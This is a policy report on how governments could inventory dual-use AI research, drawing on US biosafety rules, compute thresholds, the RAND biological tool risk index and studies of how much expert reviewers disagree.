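# Building national inventories of dual-use AI research in universities and small firms

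## What a national inventory would record, and why none exists

Dual-use research has legitimate uses, but its results could also be used for weapons or to cause other serious harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), it includes models that design proteins, software that detects vehicles in drone video, and programs that find security flaws in other programs. A few large companies do some of this work, and governments are paying them increasing attention. University laboratories and small firms do much of the rest, and no government is known to have a single register of who is doing what.

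An inventory of dual-use AI research would be a maintained list of projects, tools or teams, detailed enough for officials to assess each entry and return to it later. Each entry would need to record at least who is doing the work and where, who funds it, what the tool can do, and who can get access to it. Access to a trained model depends largely on who has its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run and alter it. Entries would also need updating, because a laboratory that won a grant to predict the shapes of proteins may two years later have a model that designs new ones.

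Existing government AI inventories cover the systems that governments themselves use. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) recounts that a 2020 census found 157 such uses across 64 of 142 US federal agencies, and that an executive order and a statute then required agencies to list theirs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) reports that Canada's first government-wide register, published in November 2025, has more than 400 systems. Most countries have less. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) cites a survey of 36 countries in which 35 used AI somewhere in government, three reported a mandatory register, and ten had a voluntary one. The paper's main finding, which also applies to research, is that what a register shows depends on which bodies must report, which fields the form has, and whether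 anyone fills them in.

The closest precedent for a list of research is one that Congress ordered from the Pentagon. Legislators worried that nobody was coordinating the department's many AI programmes, so they asked for a list of them all, with budget lines, funding and any academic or industry partners. The department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center delivered a first version in April 2021, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The list held 685 accounts, most of them for research and development. Their subjects ranged from unmanned systems to target recognition, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022).

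The Pentagon's inventory had large gaps. The center left out all classified work and everything paid for from operations and maintenance budgets, because it had not fully converted the budget documents into machine-readable form. It could not estimate how many activities were missing, and it left better data on contracts with universities and companies for a second phase. When GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department, it found no consistent definition of AI and no common method for tracking it. The Pentagon has since issued a shared vocabulary and a roadmap for the inventory, and GAO has closed both recommendations. But the department was listing its own spending, on orders from Congress, which funds it. A national inventory would need comparable answers from outside organizations, many of which are not required to report this information to the government.

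### What officials would use it for

One use of an inventory is to assess risk across a whole field. The July 2026 *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) directs the White House science office to convene an interagency group that will monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Such a group would want to know how many teams can build a given kind of tool and how fast that number is growing, but it wouldn't need the teams' names.

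Protecting sensitive work from theft does require names, and the US record here is limited. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) found that the Commerce Department had identified no risk factors to guide its visits to universities, while the Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities on a single factor. Commerce later settled on three factors and chose 20 universities for priority attention. These lists all rank institutions, so an agent assigned to a university with hundreds of laboratories still has to work out which ones to visit.

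Officials might also use an inventory to target help, such as security advice or safer computing facilities, or restrictions, such as a licence condition or a funding ban. Entries used for restrictions need to be the most accurate, because a mistake harms a particular person or firm.

The remaining purpose is warning, for which speed matters more than completeness. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed a warning system in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024). "Finders", such as company staff or independent security researchers, would report a dangerous capability (an ability of an AI system that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks). A government coordinator would sort the reports and pass them to "defenders" who could prepare countermeasures. Kraprayoon and colleagues planned for between 100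 and 1,000 reports a year and expected most of the early ones to come from five to ten companies. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) found that government and industry still had no established channel for sharing information about biological risks from AI. Hersman was writing about the leading AI companies, which have staff whose job is to talk to the federal government, whereas most university laboratories have nobody in that role for AI risk.

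### Three different worries

Talk of "dual-use AI" tends to run together three concerns that call for different lists.

A country may want to know which civilian research contributes to its own weapons. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in AI. Many of the military systems they survey rely on models and tools from civilian research, and the researchers often do not know that their work may shape combat. The government, as the customer, may want the work to go faster, while legislators or the researchers may want to know where it ends up.

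Concern about a rival's military is mostly about whom universities and firms deal with. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that China's People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two, close to three-quarters were firms that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. State-owned companies and defence-linked institutes still made up eleven of the fifteen largest winners. Covering the findings, Defense One (2025) describes a company selling drones and software that fuses data from thermal sensors, which a fishing boat's crew could use to spot ships at night. The vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions in CSET's data are under no US sanctions, so a laboratory that checks a prospective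 partner against the sanctions list will usually find nothing. An inventory built for this concern therefore has to record collaborators, investors and customers as carefully as the technology.

The concern with dangerous capabilities is that the work could help anyone. Hersman cites a benchmark on which leading models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists by 2025, though she notes that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make weapons. Checking the nationality of a laboratory's students gives no protection if the laboratory posts the weights of a hazardous model online.

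Existing rules already mix these concerns. The July 2026 policy is mainly about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, whoever might misuse them. It does not prohibit purely computational biology, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Whether it prohibits computational work therefore depends on who the partner is, not on how powerful the tool is. That may be defensible, but a list compiled under the policy would be a poor guide to which tools are dangerous.

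### Why small teams are hard to see

Large AI developers are few and easy to detect. The 2024 early-warning proposal would have required reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few companies would cross. The newest federal scheme, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), also focuses on frontier models. It directs agencies to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By October the resulting framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

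Small teams can do significant work far below any such threshold. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) draws on an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. This is roughly 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the reporting threshold, and Scher calls computing on this scale effectively undetectable. The analysis covered neither protein models nor drone vision, so it is indirect evidence here. Scher also points out that many ideas that work in small trials fail at larger scale, and that proving them takes more chips and leaves more traces. But a specialised tool may never need testing at larger scale.

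The number of laboratories and startups makes the problem worse. A government can station an official at each of five companies, but not at every laboratory and startup, and budgets as small as theirs rarely stand out in anyone's accounts.

Open publication makes academic work visible, though usually after it is finished. It also explains why nobody built a register. Since 1985 a presidential directive has kept fundamental research, broadly the kind that scientists share openly, free of most restrictions, on the theory that openness at American universities is a strategic advantage. That theory gave the US government a stated reason, for four decades, not to ask what researchers were working on. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as under pressure, largely because of worries about China.

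Federal oversight of risky biology developed around federal grants, and the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier policies did not cover research funded in other ways. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for a strategy within 180 days to "govern, limit, and track" such research. The July 2026 policy still left privately funded research to a working group that will explore options. Institutions that take federal life-science money must now report their riskiest privately funded experiments once a year. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal funds.

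### Asking, gating and observing

A state has three basic ways of learning what researchers are doing.

One way to compile an inventory is to ask, usually through an attestation, a signed statement by a researcher or institution that a project does or does not fall in a restricted category. Asking is cheap and can identify work at an early stage, but the answer depends on the respondent's honesty and, probably more often, on whether the respondent recognises the category. Even government agencies ordered to report their own AI use have done so poorly. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that audits have found the federal inventories of AI use incomplete or inaccurate.

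A government can collect information by making people apply for something they want, such as a grant or an export licence. Applicants answer its questions because they get nothing otherwise. The resulting files can be detailed, but they cover only people who need the money or the permission.

A government can also build an inventory by reading papers, patents, public code, job advertisements and procurement notices. CSET mapped Chinese suppliers this way, without their cooperation. Scher points to an older model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which systematically collects and analyses open scientific literature as part of its checks on nuclear programmes. This method needs nobody's consent, but it finds nothing about firms that publish nothing, and the information often comes late.

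In practice the methods overlap. The July 2026 policy asks scientists for an attestation when they apply for a grant, so the prospect of funding gives them a reason to answer. Observation can then be used to check the answers, as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* suggests doing with government documents. If a laboratory attests that it does no sensitive work and then publishes a plainly sensitive paper, someone can notice the contradiction, but only if the two records are compared.

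### Three imaginary projects

How well these methods work depends on the project, and three invented ones give a fair spread.

In Project A, a university laboratory with a federal life-science grant is training a biological design tool, an AI model that learns from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The team wants better enzymes and vaccines, but someone else could use the model to design something harmful. This ought to be the easy case because a federal agency already has a file on the laboratory, but the work happens entirely on computers, where the rules for risky biology are weakest.

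Project B is a four-person, venture-funded startup that builds target recognition software for drones. It raises both military concerns, because its software could end up in its own country's weapons or, through an investor, a customer or a departing employee, in a rival's. It has no federal grant and little reason to publish. It resembles the young private vendors in CSET's data, except that CSET could find those vendors because they had already won military contracts, which the buyer had announced.

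In Project C, a doctoral student publishes an agent that finds flaws in software. An agent is a program that lets an AI model carry out a series of steps on its own. This one runs on a commercial model rented over the internet, so there is no large chip purchase or training run for anyone to detect. Defenders could use the agent to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to break into them. Kraprayoon and colleagues identified nearly the same case as a gap in the US system: an independent researcher who posts details of a dangerous cyber capability online before any official has heard of it.

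Any scheme for finding A, B and C can be judged on its coverage, how easily it can be evaded, and its chilling effect. Coverage is the share of relevant work that the inventory includes. It is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what is missing, which the Pentagon could not supply even for its own programmes. Evasion is how easily someone can stay off the list by describing a project differently, changing funders or moving the work abroad. The chilling effect is the legitimate research or collaboration that people abandon or never begin because of a rule or the fear of it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments that are unsure what AI means for national security to over-regulate, and mention publication blackouts and travel restrictions on researchers as possible results.

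The criteria conflict. A broad definition with stiff penalties might well bring project A's laboratory onto the list, but it would also bring in many harmless ones and might persuade project C's student to pick another thesis topic. Relying on published papers would deter almost nobody but would probably miss project B.

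## Deciding which AI work belongs on the list

The right breadth for a definition depends partly on what a single entry describes. An inventory could list Project A's laboratory as a funded project, a series of papers, a model, a training dataset or a group of people, but each choice leaves something out.

### What one entry describes

Funders and review committees already organize their work by project. A project record can exist before there are any results, while the researchers can still change their plans, but it describes only what they intended to do. A model may stay in use for years after the grant that paid for it has ended, and a company like the one behind project B may have no project file that any official has seen.

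Papers are easier to find, but they come late and do not match tools one to one. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI describes its database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. The database has separate tables for models and papers because one paper can describe several models. Working back from papers, Epoch AI found the institution and country for only about 72% of the models, and it knows little about what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use.

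A list of models comes closer to what could do harm, but one model can have many variants. Epoch AI's database includes 253 fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone trained further for a particular task. Of these, 58 build on ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. Listing only ESM-2 would hide those 58 models, but listing every variant would fill the inventory with near-duplicates.

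Models also change under the same name. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the model completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. An inventory entry based on the earlier version would have been wrong. A list of models would also miss some work entirely. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that an agent's capability can lie as much in the software around a model as in the model itself, and project C's student wrote only that software.

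Datasets exist before the models trained on them, so they are an attractive early point of control. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest would hold the vast majority of data and carry no restrictions. The highest would hold data from which a model could learn how variants of potentially pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. As evidence that data matters, the paper cites ESM3 and Evo 2, two models whose developers left certain viral data out of training. Both did worse on virus-related tasks as a result, and Evo 2 improved when researchers later fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans.

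The scheme assumes, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, that measurements of what viruses do will be especially important, but several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from ordinary sequence data, the levels will need revision. The scheme also would not transfer easily to projects B and C, because drone footage and public code have no small, obviously hazardous subset. Even so, interest in controlling data is growing. A RAND report covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools.

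Teams outlast their projects and models, and officials can visit a team in person. But a laboratory may have one sensitive project among ten, and a list of names casts suspicion on people whose other work is harmless. Teams can also span countries. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI had organisation data, 249 came from collaborations between organisations in different countries.

A practical inventory would probably list each team as the point of contact and link its projects, models, datasets and papers to that entry. The inventory's compilers would still have to decide which ones qualify.

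### Lists of technologies

The simplest test is whether the work appears on a list drawn up in advance. A researcher can apply it in minutes without an expert's help, and two universities using the same list should mostly reach the same answer. But the list covers only what its drafters foresaw.

From 2012 to 2026, US policy used the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The policy required review only of work involving listed agents, toxins or experimental outcomes. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) studied four student projects that had worried biosecurity experts, none of which would have needed a formal review.

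Drafters can widen the list, but it may then cover too many teams. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of Epoch AI's database, so an entry for "protein design" would bring in hundreds of teams working on enzymes, drugs and vaccines. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts protein design in a moderate risk tier but says the tier depends on context, with more concern where the designer can also get the molecules made. A list of technologies doesn't record that context.

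### Counting training compute

Governments that wanted a more precise criterion have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, no longer in force, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

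There are good reasons to use a compute threshold for large language models, the kind behind chatbots. The amount of compute used to train these models has strongly predicted what they can do, and only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, a threshold lets regulators single out a few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority alone.

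For biological design tools, size is a poor guide to danger. The same US order had set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024, Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. Where Epoch AI could find figures, training ranged from about 10^17 operations, a millionth of the threshold and roughly a day's work for one graphics chip, to 10^24.

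Lowering the compute threshold would not help much, because biological tools are so varied that compute is a poor guide to their hazards. Epoch AI thinks that progress in the field depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities relevant to misuse. A small model trained on sensitive viral measurements could worry an expert more than a huge one trained on plant proteins.

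Thresholds are becoming less reliable for language models too. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 with this extra computing. The effect is limited because many of these techniques eventually stop yielding improvements. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility of a lower threshold for models trained to use the extra computing. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen, and that seems right for large models.

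### When the team only rents the model

Project C's student trains nothing and pays for the rented model by use, so the project scores zero on training compute.

A test that AISI published in December 2026 gives an idea of how little such work can cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, then set AI models to break into it without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

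A doctoral student could pay $168 out of pocket. But an ordinary customer could not get this result just by paying, because AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The figure is best read as the price of the computing for someone who already has access to a model without those safeguards. No spending threshold could distinguish such a small sum from ordinary use.

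Renting a model leaves customer records with the company that runs it, but AISI notes that people can host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without returning any data to the provider. These models trail the best closed ones by about seven months in the tests covered by The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but they can be far cheaper. A standard run on AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

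### Testing what a tool can do

Another test for inclusion is to measure the capability directly, as AISI did in its exercise. This comes closest to what officials want to know, and it works whether a team trained its model, rented it or downloaded it. But it is slow: AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. A government can justify that much work for a dozen leading models, but hardly for a thousand university tools.

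In biology, the test itself can also be dangerous. Halstead explains that testers of chatbots mostly check whether a model helps novices obtain knowledge that experts already have. Testing a design tool may mean asking it for something new, such as a more harmful virus, and then making the virus to see whether the design works. Developers report a risk-related evaluation for only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database, and 68% of those are large general-purpose language models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* likewise says that basic measurements of biological models are missing, although several tests exist for general-purpose AI.

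Measured capability also depends on the user. Halstead thought in 2024 that novices were unlikely to get far with biological tools, which require both scientific and programming knowledge, but that general-purpose AI might eventually operate the tools for them. By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was treating this combination as a risk in its own right. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design or experimental planning, especially when agents use them. A tool that was safe because unskilled users could do little with it may need another review once an agent can run it.

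Halstead proposed instead that governments list dangerous capabilities and then search the published literature for evidence that existing tools have them. This is cheaper than testing and creates no new hazards, but it depends on what developers choose to publish.

### The RAND index of biological tools

The most developed attempt at this is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools, by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes their method.

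The researchers first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, selected 57 at the leading edge of the field, and recorded when and where each had appeared. They then assessed these 57 on misuse-relevant capability (what a tool could contribute to a harmful project) and on maturity and availability (how ready it is for use and how easily someone can get it). They used a composite score to sort the tools into three groups.

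The team rated 13 of the 57 finalists "Red", meaning it recommended action. Another 15 were "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The Red share, 23%, can't be applied to all 1,131 tools because the team had picked the finalists for being advanced.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), eight of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) are fully open source. This is partly a result of the scoring method, which counts availability, so a downloadable tool should rank higher than an equally capable one that can't be downloaded. The finding still matters for an inventory because developers cannot recall a tool once they have released it, so an inventory can record who made each of the eight tools but not who now has them.

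The index is also hard to turn into a national list. The finalists come from 24 countries, so any one government probably has authority over only a few of the 13. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, which suggests that a list revised every two years would miss much of the most advanced work.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the published index does not name the tools it assessed. There is a good case for withholding the names. Halstead wanted such assessments kept private and warned that even a review of published work could draw attention to dangerous information. But without the names, outside scientists cannot check the scores, and a laboratory cannot look up or contest its own rating.

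RAND is now building a successor that tries to meet both needs. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated service with summaries for the public and detailed assessments for trusted governments. Software will eventually search the web for new tools and screen them, and experts will then review the ones that look most important. Developers will get a calculator that estimates risk from a model's characteristics and planned release, and directs them to voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator could also be useful to governments, because a laboratory could attach the calculator's results to a declaration.

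Such a record would naturally include a field for safeguards, but it would be empty for most biological tools. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models in its database. The share was 95% among large general-purpose language models and 1.4% among the rest. An earlier survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological tools.

These figures are a weak guide to danger. Most biological tools pose little risk and may need no safeguards, and Epoch AI did not assess whether existing safeguards work. A developer can leave data on hazardous viruses out of training, but anyone with the model's weights may be able to restore the missing ability through fine-tuning. Epoch AI removes the safeguard details from its public database and shares them on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

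### How far experts agree

A composite score looks more precise than the judgements behind it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also assigns tools to risk tiers, but presents the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating policy, not as a validated scoring system. Greene and colleagues measured how much such judgements vary, though for ordinary biology projects rather than AI tools.

The study's reviewers were 18 people with experience in reviewing risky research and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. They assessed four real iGEM projects. One team used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and another built proteins from amino acids that nature does not use. A third helped a fungus to evade cockroaches' immune defences, and the last engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms. Reviewers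 read a packet of four to eight pages on each project they were given and worked through questions adapted from federal guidance. They then rated the risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight precautions they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Each project had eight to 11 expert reviewers and 27 to 30 student reviewers.

For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. The experts agreed with one another no more closely than the students did. Two experts picked at random agreed on about five of the eight precautions. Two of eight experts would have stopped the insect project, and one of eight would have stopped the psilocybin project. Students saw somewhat more risk on average, mostly because they rated the psilocybin project 3.5, while the experts rated it 1.8. Greene and colleagues suspect that the groups may have disagreed about whether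 making an illegal drug counts as dual use. Answering the guided questions between two rounds of rating made no measurable difference to the students' scores.

The experts disagreed most on a more general question, about what percentage of current synthetic biology research has the potential to be DURC. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%, even though they had the government's definition in front of them. Their average was 46% and the students' was 48%, so the averages alone would have suggested agreement. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of projects have little or no such potential.

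The study probably overstates how much real reviewers disagree. Committees discuss a case before deciding, and they can question the researchers, which these reviewers could not do. The projects were also borderline by design, since the competition's rules exclude plainly dangerous work. With so few experts, the exact percentages are uncertain. But an inventory needs judgement for borderline cases, and discussion cannot supply a view that no committee member holds.

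Greene and colleagues calculated how often a review committee would, by chance, include no one who wanted to stop a project. If a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, the chance that a five-member committee, the minimum under US policy, includes none of them is 0.75^5, or about 24%. For the psilocybin project it is 0.875^5, or about 51%. If 200 universities each reviewed a project identical to the insect one, about 47 of the committees would have no member who wanted to stop it, so the universities might record identical projects differently.

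A national list compiled from hundreds of separate committees would partly reflect who sat on them. If the rule were to list everything rated 3 or above, the same project could be listed at one university and left off at another. A university with many entries might be doing riskier research or might just have more cautious reviewers, and officials could not tell which from the number of entries. Committees could instead report facts, such as what a model was trained on and who can download it, and leave the rating to a single national panel. That would make entries comparable, but if the panel overlooked a type of risk, it would do so across the whole country.

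Some of the remedies Greene and colleagues propose would help either arrangement. Reviewers could all get the same background information, including how often such projects succeed and what is known about the people who might misuse them. Instructions could define disputed terms, such as "illegal drugs". Forms could require reviewers to state what they think might be harmed and how, which would show when they disagree about facts. Committee members could write down their views before any discussion, so that a confident colleague is less able to sway them. Where experts already agree, a standing rule could replace review. For example, more than 80% of assessments of the psilocybin project called for tighter security, so tighter security could be the default for work on psychoactive compounds.

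Differences in values are harder to remove. Greene and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a level of risk so low that almost everyone would accept it, then requires whatever precautions are needed to reach that level. They concede that the risks of misused biology are much harder to model than those of a reactor accident. Cheaper precautions would also reduce the need for agreement, because a committee that can act at little cost does not have to settle how large the risk is. They also suggest that less experienced reviewers might handle simple triage, if further research confirms that experts do no better. This could help with an inventory that has thousands of candidate entries, which would need many reviewers.

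## Reviews of high-risk research: what institutions must declare

The Pentagon's AI inventory covered the department's own spending. Since 2012, the US government has relied on scientists and their institutions to find and report risky projects in biology.

### The 2012 policy and its three filters

The system grew out of a dispute over bird flu. Two research teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. In November 2011, a federal advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. After the scientists revised their papers, the board voted unanimously to release one in full and 12 to 6 to release the other with further changes. The government issued its policy on dual-use research of concern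 on March 29, 2012, the day before the board's vote.

*Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012) describes three steps that federal agencies had to follow in reviewing research they funded or conducted. They first identified projects involving any of 15 agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. They then checked whether the work would produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce, any of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, or recreating an extinct agent. Finally, they decided whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

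An official can apply the first filter by reading a project summary, but the last requires judgement. Patterson, then NIH's associate director for science policy, told the agency's advisers that it required more judgement than decisions about animal or human-subject research. She added that scientists were not trained to consider how others might misuse their work. Some narrowing was necessary because most life-science research could conceivably count as dual-use.

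The 2012 reviews were partly a stocktaking exercise, since one of their stated purposes was to collect information for a later policy. In GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials said that roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involved the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024, and so passed the first filter. The health agencies report the outcomes of their DURC reviews to the White House, along with the precautions they took, but do not regularly publish them.

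GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services release more of this information, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish it because nothing required them to. Officials at two other agencies supported releasing general figures, such as how many projects their agencies had turned down because of risk.

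A separate review, set up in 2017, covered proposals to create, transfer or use especially dangerous enhanced pathogens. By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects to it. Three went ahead after researchers changed or removed parts of the work, and the fourth received no funding. The two sets of figures come from different policies, but together they suggest that far fewer projects need a decision from the department than use a listed pathogen. An inventory of every project that uses a listed pathogen would consist mostly of work that nobody intended to restrict.

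### Wider definitions after 2014

A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other research institutions to set up an institutional review entity if they received federal life-science money and worked with the 15 agents. This committee would identify and oversee DURC, and could include members of an existing biosafety committee. From then on, decisions about what counted as DURC also depended on which experts each institution had appointed.

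The next revision, in May 2024, combined the DURC rules with those for pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that the revision "vastly expands" the range of agents and experiments that need review. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but that month Executive Order 14292 directed the White House science office to revise or replace it. The order also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly experiments that make a pathogen more harmful.

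Agencies then had to find such research quickly. NIH told everyone holding its awards to review their ongoing projects by June 30, 2025, and the Department of Agriculture asked for similar reports covering all sources of funding, according to guidance from the University of Maine. This was close to a one-off inventory, since all award holders had to look for the same thing by the same date. The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody research had no direct connection to a pathogen. The exercise showed that a government can survey its grant holders in weeks, but also that a hurried survey with a broad definition may include much work that specialists do not consider very dangerous.

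The United States has one compulsory register in this field. Anyone who keeps or uses certain listed pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, regardless of who funds the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes this program as the only part of the biosafety system with legally enforceable penalties. In 2022, 187 registered organisations had laboratories at the second-highest containment level, and eight had laboratories at the highest level. The program works partly because listed agents are physical materials kept in facilities that inspectors can visit. A biological design tool is a file that its developer can copy to another computer in minutes, so a register of people who possess one would be much harder to enforce.

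### What happens to a proposal under the 2026 policy

The policy of July 20, 2026 replaced the DURC policies. It kept the seven effects almost unchanged but dropped the list of 15 agents, so the effects now apply to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm living things or damage food, water or equipment.

The consequences are also more severe. Under the 2012 policy, a project that met the definition of DURC got extra oversight. Under the new policy, research cannot receive federal money if it has a substantial risk of producing one of the seven effects and could seriously harm society. A separate category covers "potential" cases, in which experts would expect such an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Agencies can fund these only after an outside review confirms that they are not in the prohibited category.

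The United States Government presents the result as "a single, clear standard". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls on risky pathogen research, told the original publisher of the 虎嗅网 article that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

For example, a professor who wants to study how a flu virus might escape a vaccine must decide whether her project meets either definition, and attest to her answer in writing, before she applies for a federal grant. If it might meet one, she and her university's review entity also prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. Her application must name the project's key people, including any foreign collaborators, and describe any work she plans to do abroad.

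The university then attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher answered correctly, and its designated contact for this kind of research certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. Every award must also state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the federal False Claims Act, so a false attestation could expose the university to a fraud claim as well as the loss of a grant.

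If the funding agency is seriously considering the proposal, it reviews the professor's attestation for risks that she and the university missed. It sends the attestation to a new independent review body and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The professor and the review entity now have to write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must explain how she will change the experiments so that they do not produce a prohibited result. A plan to do prohibited work in a safer laboratory would not qualify.

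The third-party body is to include specialists in fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, and intelligence and defence agencies will be able to share information with it. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. If the professor gets her grant, the university's review entity checks the project at least once a year. If the work appears to fall in the prohibited category, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. She or the university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such work.

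The university has other duties that do not depend on the researcher's grant. Each year, it must report risky research with non-federal funding to its main federal life-science funder. It must also train its researchers annually and record who has accepted the policy.

These duties could extend to small companies, because the policy's definition of a research institution includes firms and sole proprietorships. A startup with one federal life-science grant would have to evaluate all its life-science research, including work funded by investors. It might also need a review entity with at least five qualified members who have no conflict of interest. One part of the policy requires this only of institutions whose federally funded work could be dangerous, but another requires it of every institution that receives federal life-science funding. A four-person firm that needed such an entity would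 have to find most or all of its members outside the company.

### Who holds the records

The procedure creates several kinds of record, which end up in different places.

| Record | What it covers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator's attestation | Whether a proposal falls in a risky category | Funding agency; for some proposals, also OMB and the third-party body |
| Institution's certification | Whether the application is accurate and the investigator answered correctly | Funding agency |
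| List of key personnel | Names, affiliations and foreign collaborators | Funding agency |
| Full assessment and risk plan | Planned experiments, likely harms and precautions | Institution, funding agency and third-party body |
| Annual report on other funding | Risky research that the institution conducts with non-federal money | Institution's main federal life-science funder |
| Training record | Researchers who have accepted the policy | Institution |

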